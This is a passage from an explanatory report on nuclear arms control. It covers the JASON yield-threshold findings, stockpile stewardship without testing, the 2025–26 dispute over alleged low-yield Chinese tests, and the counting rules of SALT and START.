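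Drell and colleagues found that 500 tons was the lowest yield at which the United States would learn much from tests. A test of that size is large enough for the boost gas to ignite and begin to burn. Von Hippel and colleagues had similarly estimated from public physics that this takes at least 400 tons. If a primary reaches this stage, designers can extrapolate to its full yield with some confidence, provided the real weapon is identical to the one they tested. Such tests could help maintain an ageing stockpile. For example, if a factory had to remake a primary in twenty years with different processes or materials, a 500-ton test would give engineers evidence that the new version works.

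The same example shows why the panel did not recommend such tests. The uncertainty comes from changes that manufacturers will make later, so a few years of testing before the CTBT, the permanent comprehensive ban then under negotiation, would not remove it. Those tests would improve the theory of boosting and the computer codes, but they could not check a primary that did not exist yet. To be of direct use, 500-ton tests would have to continue for as long as the country kept its weapons. The panel called this "tantamount to remaking a CTBT into a threshold test ban treaty".

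Tests at lower yields would tell designers less. Under a 100-ton limit, they could examine the fission before boosting, but the panel considered this a partial and possibly misleading guide to a weapon's performance. Hydronuclear tests, which release less energy than four pounds of TNT, require engineers to alter the primary so drastically that its implosion no longer resembles that of the real weapon. At best, these tests could confirm that a warhead would not produce a nuclear yield if its explosives went off by accident at a single point. The United States had already established this for its arsenal and did not need to do so again.

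Tests of 500 tons would not be enough for very serious faults either. If engineers lost confidence in a warhead and had to certify a repair, they might need to fire the primary at full yield and confirm that it ignites the secondary, which takes more than about 10 kt. The panel did not expect this to happen, and noted that if it did, the United States could withdraw from the treaty under a standard clause that lets a state leave when its supreme national interests are at stake. In the panel's view, money and effort would be better spent on inspecting warheads, understanding how they age, and widening the margin between a primary's expected yield and the yield needed to ignite the secondary.

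The panel reached these conclusions on the assumption that the United States would not develop new designs. The United States had also carried out more than a thousand tests, about 150 of them on modern weapon types in the previous twenty years. A country with fewer test results, or one that wanted new warheads, might value a 500-ton test more.

### How the United States chose zero

American officials had been arguing over a small yield allowance since President Clinton extended the testing moratorium in July 1993. The Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons that year, according to a Livermore history cited in Schneider's *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2026). Paul Robinson, a former director of Sandia, recalled in 2012 that the laboratories had asked in 1995 for a limit somewhat below a kiloton so they could check whether a warhead's first stage was working.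 Both requests make sense in light of the JASON findings, since a much lower limit would have ruled out any test of boosting.

The JASON panel completed its summary on 3 August 1995. Eight days later, Clinton announced that the United States would seek a ban on all nuclear explosions, however small. He attached conditions, including a programme to maintain the stockpile without testing and a readiness to withdraw if a critical weapon could no longer be certified.

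The panel had weakened the technical case for an allowance, and diplomacy also counted against one. In 1995, the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had to decide whether to extend it. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* recounts that states without nuclear weapons pressed then for a test ban, and secured a commitment to finish the negotiations by the end of 1996. A treaty that let the nuclear powers keep setting off 500-ton explosions indefinitely would have been hard to present as the ban they had promised. It would also have favoured the countries with the most test data, since they could learn the most from small explosions.

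A zero-yield limit was stricter than earlier ideas of a comprehensive ban. Carter's negotiators had treated explosions of up to 100 kg of TNT equivalent as compatible with such a ban, and American scientists conducted more than 35 hydronuclear tests during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. The 1996 treaty sets no numerical yield limit and prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The main negotiating states understood this to ban any experiment with a self-sustaining chain reaction, so subcritical experiments remain legal.

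A ban with no yield threshold avoids arguments over how large an explosion was, like those over the 1974 treaty, but distant instruments cannot detect the smallest explosions it prohibits. How much this matters depends on what a country could gain by cheating. A 2012 National Academy of Sciences study, quoted by the Arms Control Association, concluded that even experienced nuclear states are unlikely to be able to deploy new types of strategic weapons outside the range of their past tests without several multi-kiloton explosions. Such explosions would probably be detectable. For these weapons, at least, the yields that are hard to monitor are mostly lower than those designers need to test.

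### The dispute over small tests since 2025

On 30 October 2025, shortly before meeting Xi Jinping, Donald Trump announced on social media that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said the next day that Russia and China were testing in secret. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, then suggested that Trump meant "non-critical" tests, presumably the subcritical experiments that the United States already conducts in Nevada.

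The State Department gave a different explanation in February. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that the president had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that produced a nuclear yield. He said that China had conducted one on 22 June 2020 and had been preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. He accused the Chinese military of hiding its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a device inside a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. He did not say what yield the United States intended to test.

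The CTBTO, which runs the treaty's monitoring network, replied the same day. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (Floyd, 2026) said that the network can detect nuclear explosions of about 500 tons or more and had found nothing consistent with one on that date. Chinese diplomats cited this in their denial (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). On 17 February, Floyd (2026) added that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, twelve seconds apart and both far below the 500-ton level. He said nobody could determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

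Floyd's second statement is compatible with the American account but does not confirm it. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, put the magnitude of the alleged test at 2.75 and said decoupling could have reduced the signal by a factor of 20 to 40 or more. The yield formula for the old Soviet site at Shagan River turns a magnitude of 2.75 into about 5 tons for an explosion in close contact with the rock. Multiplying by 20 to 40 gives roughly 110 to 220 tons. This estimate is rough at best, because Lop Nor, the Chinese test site, has different geology and seismologists fitted the formula to much larger explosions. It also assumes that the event was a nuclear explosion in a cavity, which is disputed. Yeaw said American officials had evidence beyond the seismic signal, but they have not published enough for outsiders to check it.

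Yields of a few hundred tons matter because boosting begins in that range. According to JASON, a 500-ton test would show whether the boost gas ignites, while a 100-ton test would mostly show the fission that comes before. Schneider, a former Pentagon official who supports renewed American testing, argues that tests of hundreds of tons could help China develop compact, high-yield warheads for missiles that carry several. He says they would also let China test small battlefield weapons at or near full yield. The second claim is easier to accept, since the National Academy of Sciences committee reached much the same conclusion about weapons of up to 1 or 2 kt. The committee was more doubtful about large warheads. Tests in this range might help an experienced country develop part of a new primary, but deploying that primary without a full-yield test would leave the country less confident in its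 arsenal than keeping the old design.

Schneider cites the JASON panel on what a 500-ton test can reveal, but omits its view that the United States had better ways to maintain its weapons. If "on an equal basis" means matching the tests that the United States attributes to China, the panel's objection still applies, and a short series would do little for the existing stockpile. If it means matching the hydronuclear tests that the United States has long suspected Russia of conducting, the benefit would be even smaller.

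The United States had not resumed explosive testing by October 2026. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball noted that no independent body had confirmed the accusations against China and Russia, and urged the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. The Russian state broadcaster RT reported in *Захарова* (2026) that Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's order a direct threat to the moratorium and said Russia was still observing its own moratorium.

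The United States has meanwhile worked on detection. On 30 September the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the American weapons laboratories, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to learn how to recognise decoupled tests (NNSA 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing for the United States and China to let each other visit their nuclear sites. The treaty provides for short-notice inspections, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States and China.

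## How did weapons work continue without nuclear explosions, and what did it achieve?

The American programme for maintaining warheads without nuclear explosions began after the 1992 testing moratorium, not under the 150-kiloton ceiling. After the last American test, in September 1992, the laboratories could no longer explode warheads to check that they worked. Congress responded in the fiscal 1994 defence act by telling the Department of Energy to preserve the country's weapons skills through a stewardship programme.

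*Science Based Stockpile Stewardship* (Drell, Callan and colleagues, 1994) is JASON's review of the department's plan to make up for the lost tests with better measurements and more computing. The plan was a change of doctrine. *Laboratory Testing in a Test Ban/Non-Proliferation Regime* (Veiluva, Burroughs and colleagues, 1995), a critique from two campaigning groups, pointed out that the laboratories had spent most of the testing era telling politicians that only nuclear explosions could guarantee safe and reliable weapons. Joseph Martz, an engineer who joined Los Alamos in the 1980s, told the laboratory's magazine that testing was "the world's biggest shortcut", because designers could find out whether a weapon worked without understanding every detail of how (Gibson, 2025, *Answers from underground*).

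### How the parts fit together

In stewardship, the laboratories have to establish whether a warhead that worked in 1985 still works after its materials have aged and a factory has replaced some of its parts. No single experiment can answer this without a nuclear test, so they study the warhead piece by piece and use computer codes to combine the results.

Weapons work without nuclear explosions starts with inspecting existing warheads. Richard Garwin's *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (Arms Control Today, 1997) describes how technicians bring back 11 warheads of each type every year, X-ray them, dismantle them and test the components. A typical weapon has about 4,000 parts, and engineers can test most of them fully, destroying some in the process. They also drop bombs and launch missiles with inert warheads that go through every step up to the firing of the explosives.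 Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough* (2007) cites about 13,000 such evaluations since 1958, which imply that faults in the non-nuclear hardware would cause 1–2% of weapons to fail. Inspectors can check the nuclear components for cracks and corrosion but cannot test them in operation.

Subcritical experiments fill part of this gap. Each fission of a plutonium nucleus releases about three neutrons. Let *k* be the average number of those neutrons that go on to split another nucleus. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out, and one initial fission leads on average to a limited total:

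total fissions = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions, a chain started by one fission averages ten fissions in total when *k* = 0.9 and a hundred when *k* = 0.99. At 1 or above, the reaction sustains itself. Experimenters keep *k* below 1, for example by making the assembly smaller than the one in a real weapon, and then shock the plutonium with explosives to see how it moves and compresses.

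The United States carried out its first two subcritical experiments in 1997, in a tunnel about 300 metres beneath the Nevada desert. The laboratories had fired a nuclear test called Ledoux there in 1990. Ron Cosimi, a former test director, told Gibson that he suggested reusing the site after the moratorium, partly to preserve the ability to test. At first, crews sealed each experiment in its own alcove and filled the alcove with grout. They now use steel vessels that contain the debris, so they can reuse the room.

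The United States conducted its 34th publicly known subcritical experiment on 14 May 2024, according to Kimball (2024) in *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*. Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 42* reported that this was still the last one publicly known in November 2025, and that officials had never confirmed whether another, planned for April 2025, took place. NNSA (2024) stated that all 34 complied with the zero-yield standard, but other governments have to take this on trust for now. In 2023 the agency offered to let them bring radiation detectors if they allowed the same at their own experiments, but Kimball found that no technical talks with Russia or China had followed. Such a check is feasible in principle, because neutrons and gamma rays fall off very quickly when no chain reaction sustains itself.

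To test a full-sized implosion, the laboratories replace the plutonium with a heavy metal that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Explosives crush this mock primary while a machine takes X-ray pictures through it, with exposures of a tiny fraction of a second. Engineers call these hydrodynamic tests because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid. Drell and colleagues judged them the closest non-nuclear imitation of a primary up to just before boosting. They recommended adding a second X-ray beam to the new machine at Los Alamos, at right angles to the first, so that designers could see the implosion in three dimensions and over time.

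These tests have the right shape but use a metal other than plutonium. Subcritical experiments do use plutonium, but the present equipment gives a poor view of the last moments of an implosion. Scorpius, an electron accelerator about 120 metres long, should take four X-ray pictures of the plutonium at that late stage. Los Alamos expects to have it running in the early 2030s. A second device, ZEUS, will fire neutrons into the imploding plutonium to measure how close *k* comes to 1.

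Designers study fusion at the National Ignition Facility at Livermore, where 192 laser beams heat a small metal container until X-rays inside it crush a capsule of fusion fuel. This resembles, on a tiny scale, how a primary ignites a secondary. The facility opened in 2009 and missed its 2012 target for ignition. In December 2022, a capsule released more fusion energy (3.15 megajoules) than the lasers had put in (2.05). A shot in April 2025 released 8.6 megajoules, the energy of about two kilograms of TNT. That is slightly more than the four-pound limit Americans use to define a hydronuclear test, but the shot was still legal under the usual reading of the test ban. According to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), the State Department reads the treaty as a ban on explosions, not on every release of nuclear energy, and lists laser fusion among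 the permitted activities.

### From measurements to a verdict on a warhead

The computer codes combine these results. A code divides the warhead into many small cells and stores the density, temperature and motion of the material in each. It then advances in very short time steps, calculating at each one how the cells push on their neighbours, how heat and neutrons pass between them, and how many nuclei split or fuse. The experiments supply the properties of the materials, such as how strongly plutonium resists compression at a given density.

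Designers check a code by running it on warheads that the United States fired before 1992. The country conducted 1,054 nuclear tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. If the code reproduces the yields and other measurements from those tests, designers have some reason to trust it on a warhead that has changed slightly since it was tested. But a match is weaker evidence than it looks, because designers in the testing era often adjusted numbers in the code until it agreed with the result. Much of the work since then has been to replace those adjustments with measured physics.

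The verdict on a primary depends on two quantities. The margin is the difference between the lowest yield that designers expect from it and the lowest yield that will ignite the secondary. The uncertainty is how far wrong those estimates could be. Designers compare them as a ratio:

confidence ratio = margin ÷ uncertainty

Suppose a secondary needs 8 kt from its primary and designers expect at least 10 kt, a margin of 2 kt. If the estimates could be wrong by 1 kt, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2, and the warhead passes. If they could be wrong by 3 kt, the same warhead would fail. Experiments and computing can therefore raise the ratio by reducing the uncertainty. Engineers can also increase the margin. In their 1995 study, Drell and colleagues suggested two straightforward ways to do this, adjusting the amount of boost gas in a warhead or replacing the gas more often.

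### Computing power and money

The programme's computers became about 1.7 million times faster over 28 years, doubling in speed roughly every 16 months. In late 1996, Sandia's ASCI Red became the first computer to perform a trillion operations a second. Livermore's El Capitan reached 1.74 quintillion in November 2024.

The gain in detail is much smaller. When a programmer halves the width of the cells in a three-dimensional calculation, the number of cells rises eightfold, and the code usually has to take twice as many steps because each must be shorter. The work therefore grows with the fourth power of the resolution:

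work ∝ (1 ÷ cell width)⁴

By this rule, 1.7 million times the computing power would make cells about 36 times narrower, but the laboratories used much of the increase for other things, such as moving from two dimensions to three and including more of the physics.

In 1994, Drell and colleagues expected networks of desktop workstations to do much of the work, and they advised the laboratories to find out whether they needed supercomputers at all. They were partly right, since the machines that followed were also networks, made of thousands of fairly ordinary processors, but the laboratories ended up with many of the world's largest computers.

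Spending has also grown. In 1997 the government planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on stewardship. The Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament organisation, calculated that the figure was $6 billion with waste management included, compared with an average of $3.7 billion in the same dollars during the Cold War, when the US was still building and testing weapons. By 2007 Hafemeister put annual spending at about $7 billion, and the NNSA's weapons budget for fiscal 2024 was $19.1 billion. Inflation explains only part of the increase, since it would have raised $4.5 billion to about $9 billion by then. The 2024 figure also covers new factories and several new warheads, so it overstates the cost of stewardship alone. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) puts the weapons budget of Los Alamos alone at $6 billion for fiscal 2027.

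Garwin worried early on that the expensive new facilities would compete with maintenance for money and good people. He thought only part of the laser facility's work bore directly on the stockpile, and that much of that part was more useful for maintaining skills in case the test ban collapsed. Drell and colleagues also counted retaining scientists among the programme's purposes, but saw this as a strength. They called the laser the most scientifically valuable part of the plan, particularly for fusion research, and expected that work to help keep good scientists with weapons-related skills.

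### The forecasts of 1987

In March 1987, five years before the moratorium, six members of Congress wrote to the director of Livermore. They asked him to let Ray Kidder, a physicist there, study whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and rebuilding could keep the stockpile reliable. The director agreed, but he also had his head of weapons programmes, George Miller, write a separate report. Both reports appeared in October, and they reached opposite conclusions about whether these methods could work.

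Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987), in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, accepted that experienced designers could manage without tests for a short time, until their expertise atrophied, which might take as little as three to five years. They based this on the moratorium of 1958 to 1961. They wrote that preparations could slow the loss but not stop it. They wanted better computers and more laboratory experiments, including a large fusion facility, but only as supplements to nuclear tests, which gave the only data on a whole warhead.

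Miller and colleagues' best evidence came from recent tests of two warheads from the production line, the W68 for the Poseidon missile and the W84 for a cruise missile. Both gave lower yields than experienced designers had predicted from the specifications. The designers knew that the factory versions differed slightly from the ones they had developed, but these differences did not explain the shortfall. Miller and colleagues concluded that some detail of production mattered and that nobody had known to write it down. They asked how people who had never seen a test could vouch for a weapon decades later if its own designers could not explain its behaviour.

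In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder (1987) reviewed the 14 designs whose problems advocates of testing usually cited. He found the existing stockpile robust enough that the country could trust rebuilt warheads without testing them. In an earlier reply to Jack Rosengren, *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, he had argued that three of the troubled warheads, the W45, W47 and W52, had entered service without adequate testing. If other weapons had the same problem, he argued, the government should identify them and correct the problem. Miller and colleagues answered this kind of argument by saying that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", since nobody can afford to fire one under every condition it might meet.

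Later evidence supports Kidder's view of where the old problems came from. The 1995 JASON panel found that the faults that had needed nuclear tests to resolve came mainly from incomplete or inadequate design work. Hafemeister obtained data on 39 retired warhead types that also support this view. Design flaws caused 33 of the retrofits to their nuclear parts, ageing caused five and production caused one. Engineers found these problems on average less than two years after production began, so an arsenal without new designs should have fewer of them. The data are less reassuring about very old warheads, because the military retired many of the 39 types before they reached the age of today's stockpile.

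The two sides also counted different things. Miller counted designs since 1958, including warheads from the hurried years around the first moratorium, and found that a third had needed nuclear tests after deployment. The Energy Department told Hafemeister that only four changes to stockpiled warheads had required underground tests since 1970. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that engineers had fixed most faults without a test. But they credited this to judgement the engineers had gained from earlier tests, and so expected it to be lost once those engineers were gone.

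The United States has gone more than 34 years without a test. By law, the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the head of Strategic Command assess the stockpile every year (Congressional Research Service, 2025), and none of these assessments has led to a test. The head of the NNSA said in August 2024 that there were "no technical reasons" to conduct one. Miller's report had suggested that nobody would be able to make the annual assessments, but he had to provide some of them himself as director of Livermore from 2006 to 2011.

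Judged by official confidence, the forecast of three to five years was wrong, but that confidence is imperfect evidence. No one has detonated one of these warheads since 1992, so a fault that the codes do not represent could remain unnoticed. Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich (2021), in *Tickling the Sleeping Dragon’s Tail*, also argue that the present certification system has a fundamental conflict of interest, and they want a standing independent body to review it. They nevertheless concluded that the stockpile does not need testing now, although it may one day.

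Testing had given less certainty than people tended to assume. Suppose designers test a warhead type ten times and it works every time. If they started by treating every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the chance that the true reliability is below some value *r* is now r¹¹. That leaves a 31% chance that it is below 90% and a 9% chance that it is below 80%. Each type in the stockpile received roughly ten tests. The NNSA told Hafemeister that it had never calculated a statistical reliability for nuclear yield because there had been too few tests. Both during the testing era and since, confidence in a warhead has depended mostly on the judgement of people who understood the design.

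### Did the work preserve the arsenal or advance it?

Most of the visible work has gone into life-extension programmes, in which factories replace the ageing parts of a warhead and return it to service for another twenty or thirty years. They usually reuse the pit, the plutonium core of the primary. The largest programme so far rebuilt the W76 submarine warhead between 2008 and 2018. Another combined several versions of the B61 bomb into one, the B61-12, and finished production at the end of 2024.

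These programmes have also changed what the weapons can do. The B61-12 has a guided tail, which earlier versions lacked. Its maximum yield is lower than that of some of the bombs it replaces, but its greater accuracy makes up for much of the difference against a hard target. Another version, the B61-11, which the Air Force received in 1997, has an existing nuclear package inside a hardened case that burrows into the ground. In 2019 the NNSA began to produce a W76 with a yield of only a few kilotons, and outside analysts think it did this by disabling the secondary. Each of these weapons gave military planners a new option without a nuclear test, because the engineers changed what surrounded the tested parts or used fewer of them.

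Critics predicted a more ambitious programme. Veiluva and colleagues quoted the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review, which told the Energy Department to keep the ability to design, build and certify new warheads. They argued that the nuclear powers had promised other countries an end to the arms race and that the new laboratories would keep it going by other means. Christopher Paine and Matthew McKinzie of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had long studied nuclear arsenals, developed this case in *End Run* (1997). Drawing on the department's own stewardship plan, they argued that the government meant to go on designing weapons and would use simulation to get around the purpose of the test ban. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, agreed that parts of the programme could set off another arms race and recommended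 cutting them.

The critics were right that officials intended to keep design skills, which officials never hid. Drell and colleagues assumed in 1994 that the laboratories would stay able to design and build new weapons. But they thought deploying such weapons could lead the country to resume testing, whereas the critics feared that simulation would make testing unnecessary. The Los Alamos Study Group worried instead that overfunded laboratories would needlessly introduce untested designs, creating the doubts about reliability that stewardship was meant to prevent.

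The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious attempt at a new design after the moratorium. The NNSA wanted a heavier warhead with larger margins than Cold War warheads, whose designers had cut margins to save weight. Livermore and Los Alamos competed, and in March 2007 the agency chose Livermore's design, which Hafemeister describes as the more cautious of the two. Livermore had tested its design before, while the more creative Los Alamos design had never had a nuclear test.

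Congress refused money for the next stage, and the Obama administration ended the project in 2009. The case for it had already weakened in 2006, when a JASON study found that the plutonium in most primaries would last at least a hundred years, which made old pits a poor reason to build new warheads. Many legislators also wanted the government to explain what nuclear weapons were for before it paid for a new kind. The choice of design matters more here than the cancellation. The programme was meant to show what the laboratories could do without tests, but the NNSA picked the design that was supported by an earlier nuclear test.

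The present programmes are larger. NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024) lists the W80-4 for a cruise missile, the W87-1 for land-based missiles and the W93 for submarines. It also commits the agency to producing at least 80 pits a year. The W93 is the only one of the three with a new number, so people often describe it as the first new American warhead since the Cold War. Officials say they will base its main nuclear components on designs that are in service or that the United States tested before 1992, so the warhead would be only partly new.

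Pressure for new weapons capabilities is growing. In testimony on its 2026 budget, NNSA told Congress that the stockpile remained safe and effective, but that the president needed "new and modern capabilities". Russ Olson, who runs Los Alamos's experiments in Nevada, told Gibson that subcritical experiments now help to evaluate new concepts and answer new questions about weapons design. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts worry new designs could lead to demands for explosive tests.

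Other nuclear powers also modernised under the moratorium. According to a National Research Council study, most of what Russia and China added was new missiles and submarines, which the test ban does not restrict. The study also found that nuclear states can probably modify their weapons without testing if they stay within the range of designs they have already tested. Stewardship modestly advanced the American arsenal within this range, and no new American warhead has gone outside it.

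### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

University of Edinburgh sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi generalized Miller's worry about expertise in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), drawing on interviews with weapons designers and the history of how the bomb spread. Tacit knowledge is skill that people cannot fully put into words or diagrams, and newcomers learn it by working beside someone who has it. The Soviet Union had detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb from spies but still needed about four years after the war to produce a copy. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos did not produce a bomb until 1952.

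If this knowledge exists only in people, it can disappear when they retire. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design stopped and no new generation learned it, nuclear weapons would become "uninvented" in an important though qualified sense. A country that wanted them again would have to repeat much of the invention instead of copying old plans. They thought a test ban might cause some of this loss even if no country gave up its weapons. The idea appealed to some supporters of disarmament and alarmed the laboratories.

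The rebuilding of the W76 soon provided an example. The warhead contains a classified material code-named Fogbank, which an American factory had last made in the 1980s. When the NNSA needed more, it found that the old plant was gone, few records of the process survived and most of the people who had run it had left. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the resulting delay lasted about a year and cost $69 million. Engineers built a new plant, but the material came out wrong. They eventually found that the modern process removed an impurity in one of the original ingredients, and that the material had depended on this impurity without the old workers knowing it.

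This closely matched what Miller and colleagues had described in 1987, when they wrote that "a perfect specification has never yet been written". But the engineers recovered the process without a nuclear test. Chemists could compare the new material with old samples and keep adjusting until the two matched. Rebuilding lost knowledge in such a case is expensive, but possible as long as people have something to check their work against.

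The plutonium pits were a harder case. The United States closed its pit factory at Rocky Flats in 1989. *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (Liang, 2026) reports that Los Alamos made 31 pits for the W88 warhead between 2007 and 2011. Los Alamos cast the plutonium into shape, whereas Rocky Flats had rolled and pressed it, so the metal was not quite the same. The laboratory certified the new pits through non-nuclear experiments and calculation. This is the closest episode to a trial of Kidder's claim that the country could trust rebuilt warheads without proof tests. It showed that officials were willing to do so, but it could not show that the pits would give their full yield.

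As predicted, the skills needed to conduct nuclear tests did atrophy. Frankel and colleagues doubt that the United States could resume testing as quickly as its own rules require. The people who knew how to keep an underground explosion from leaking, or how to shield cables from its electrical effects, have mostly gone, and they left poor records. The laboratories kept practising how to assess warheads but not how to conduct tests, which would explain why only the first skill survived.

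### How much still depends on the old tests

A simulation code can calculate only the physics its programmers include. In 1954 American designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing, but it produced large amounts of additional fusion fuel. More computing power would not have corrected this error, because the reaction was missing from the calculation. Modern designers know far more, and the old tests exposed many such errors in designs like theirs. An unfamiliar design has no such test record, which is the main reason the limit on new weapons has held while computing power has grown more than a millionfold.

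A National Academy of Sciences committee had reached much the same conclusion in 2002. It judged that stewardship could maintain confidence in the existing stockpile, but did not expect the laboratories to be able to certify a new nuclear design unless they accepted much lower confidence or returned to simple, single-stage weapons. In 1997, Garwin had written that a country might well design and build new weapons within its experience, but would not fully trust them. He thought it impossible to develop radically new devices, such as the X-ray laser, without tests.

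The French government planned for this limit before it stopped testing. France used its last series of tests, in 1995 and 1996, partly to validate what it called a "robust warhead". Its 2008 defence white paper, which the National Research Council quotes, explained that France could not guarantee identical copies of its existing warheads without nuclear tests. France therefore designed replacements that could tolerate small differences in manufacture. The French agreed with Miller that exact copies are impossible, but not that testing had to continue. Their solution did depend on testing the tolerant design while that was still allowed.

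In 1994, Drell and colleagues urged the US government to build an archive of every nuclear test before the people who understood them retired. They also suggested that, if doubts arose about a modern warhead, the country could bring back an older, simpler design that it had already tested. Brandon Williams, Donald Trump's 2025 nominee to run the NNSA, agreed at his hearing that data from Cold War tests had provided the scientific basis for confirming the stockpile since 1992, according to Arms Control Today's *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee*.

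Data from past nuclear tests have limits even for warheads that nobody has redesigned. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) found that plutonium in the stockpile is ageing slowly and that the changes so far do not cast doubt on how the warheads perform today. Experiments before 2010 had shown no harmful effects, but scientists have since measured gradual changes in the metal. To predict how these changes will affect a warhead in fifty years, some analysts have turned to statistical analysis of the past tests. JASON considers this difficult and risky because the tests were not designed to measure the effects of age. New subcritical experiments are more useful for this question than the old test data, and JASON wants them to begin at the new Nevada machines before 2030 if possible and by 2035 at the latest.

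How much weapons work a country can do without explosions therefore depends on how many tests it carried out before it stopped. The United States had conducted 1,054 tests when its moratorium began. AI developers under a per-run cap would similarly keep the results of every training run above the cap that they had already finished. A country that has never tested could buy similar computers and X-ray machines, but it would have no measurements from a working warhead to check its simulation codes against.

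## What did SALT and START limit, and what grew inside the limits?

Between 1972 and 2010, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) signed agreements limiting their strategic forces, meaning the missiles, submarines and bombers that could deliver warheads to the other country's homeland. None of the agreements capped warheads in storage. The table covers the main ones but not START II, which was signed in 1993 and never entered into force.

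| Agreement | Unit counted | Ceiling for each side | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (1972) | Missile launchers | Existing silos; 710 American and 950 Soviet submarine tubes | Each launcher counts as one, whatever its missile carries |
| SALT II (1979) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, later 2,250, with lower limits for those with MIRVs | One test with MIRVs makes every launcher of that type count as MIRVed |
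| START I (1991) | Deployed missiles and bombers; accountable warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads | A fixed number for each missile type; usually one, eight or ten for a bomber |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | "Strategic nuclear warheads" | 1,700 to 2,200 by the end of 2012 | None |
| New START (2010) | Deployed missiles and bombers; their warheads; all launchers | 700 missiles and bombers; 1,550 warheads; 800 launchers and bombers, including non-deployed ones | The actual load of each missile; one for each bomber |

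### Counting what satellites could see

SALT I was a five-year freeze that barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting new silos for intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972 (*1972 SALT I*, 1972). The United States had 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. A protocol capped submarine launch tubes at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, but each new tube above 656 American or 740 Soviet had to replace an older launcher. The agreement did not limit bombers or warheads (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*).

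Negotiators counted launchers because each side could check them from space. A silo takes many months to dig, and satellites could photograph that work, as well as missile submarines in the shipyard. They could not see how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. The agreement provided for no inspections and relied on "national technical means", meaning satellites and other intelligence. Both sides promised not to interfere with these or hide weapons from them. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) lists SALT I and SALT II among the treaties that states verified through their own intelligence.

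That number was about to rise because of MIRVs. A missile with MIRVs carries a small powered stage, called a bus, on top of its main rocket. After the main engines burn out, the bus steers onto a path towards the first target and releases a warhead. It then changes course slightly and releases the next, until each warhead is falling towards its own target. The United States began deploying such missiles in 1970.

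SALT I allowed both countries to modernise and replace their missiles, so they could put MIRVs in the silos and tubes they already had. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), American briefing notes defending the agreement, expected the change to take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without any new silos. The force had 1,000 silos, and 550 of them received the new three-warhead Minuteman III:

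(550 × 3) + (450 × 1) = 2,100 warheads

Warhead numbers grew more at sea. The Navy put Poseidon missiles in 496 of its 656 submarine launch tubes. Each missile carried about ten warheads, for a total of nearly 5,000.

According to Pentagon reports of the time, American strategic missiles and bombers carried about 5,700 warheads and bombs in mid-1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1979. The Soviet figure rose from about 2,500 to 5,000. These counts exclude short-range weapons and spares. The whole American stockpile shrank slightly over the same years, from about 26,500 to 24,100, because the military retired many older weapons. By outside estimates, the whole Soviet stockpile nearly doubled, from about 14,500 to 28,000.

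The agreement stopped the growth in silos, at least on paper. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* presented this as a gain for the United States, which had no plans to build more, while the Soviet Union had been adding silos quickly. The notes also conceded that the Soviets may not have intended to exceed their existing numbers. Kissinger told reporters in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully.

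SALT I also contained a weak limit on missile size. Neither country could convert silos for light missiles to hold heavy ones, or increase a silo's dimensions by more than 10–15%. But the two sides could not agree on what counted as heavy. The American delegation issued its own definition, which did not bind Moscow. The Soviet Union later replaced many of its single-warhead SS-11 missiles with the SS-19, a much larger missile that carried six warheads, and most of the extra weight fitted inside the permitted silos.

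### SALT II and the limits on new missiles

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) set a single ceiling of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981, and each side could choose its own mix. It counted launchers and bombers in storage or under repair as well as those in service. It also set three nested limits on MIRVs:

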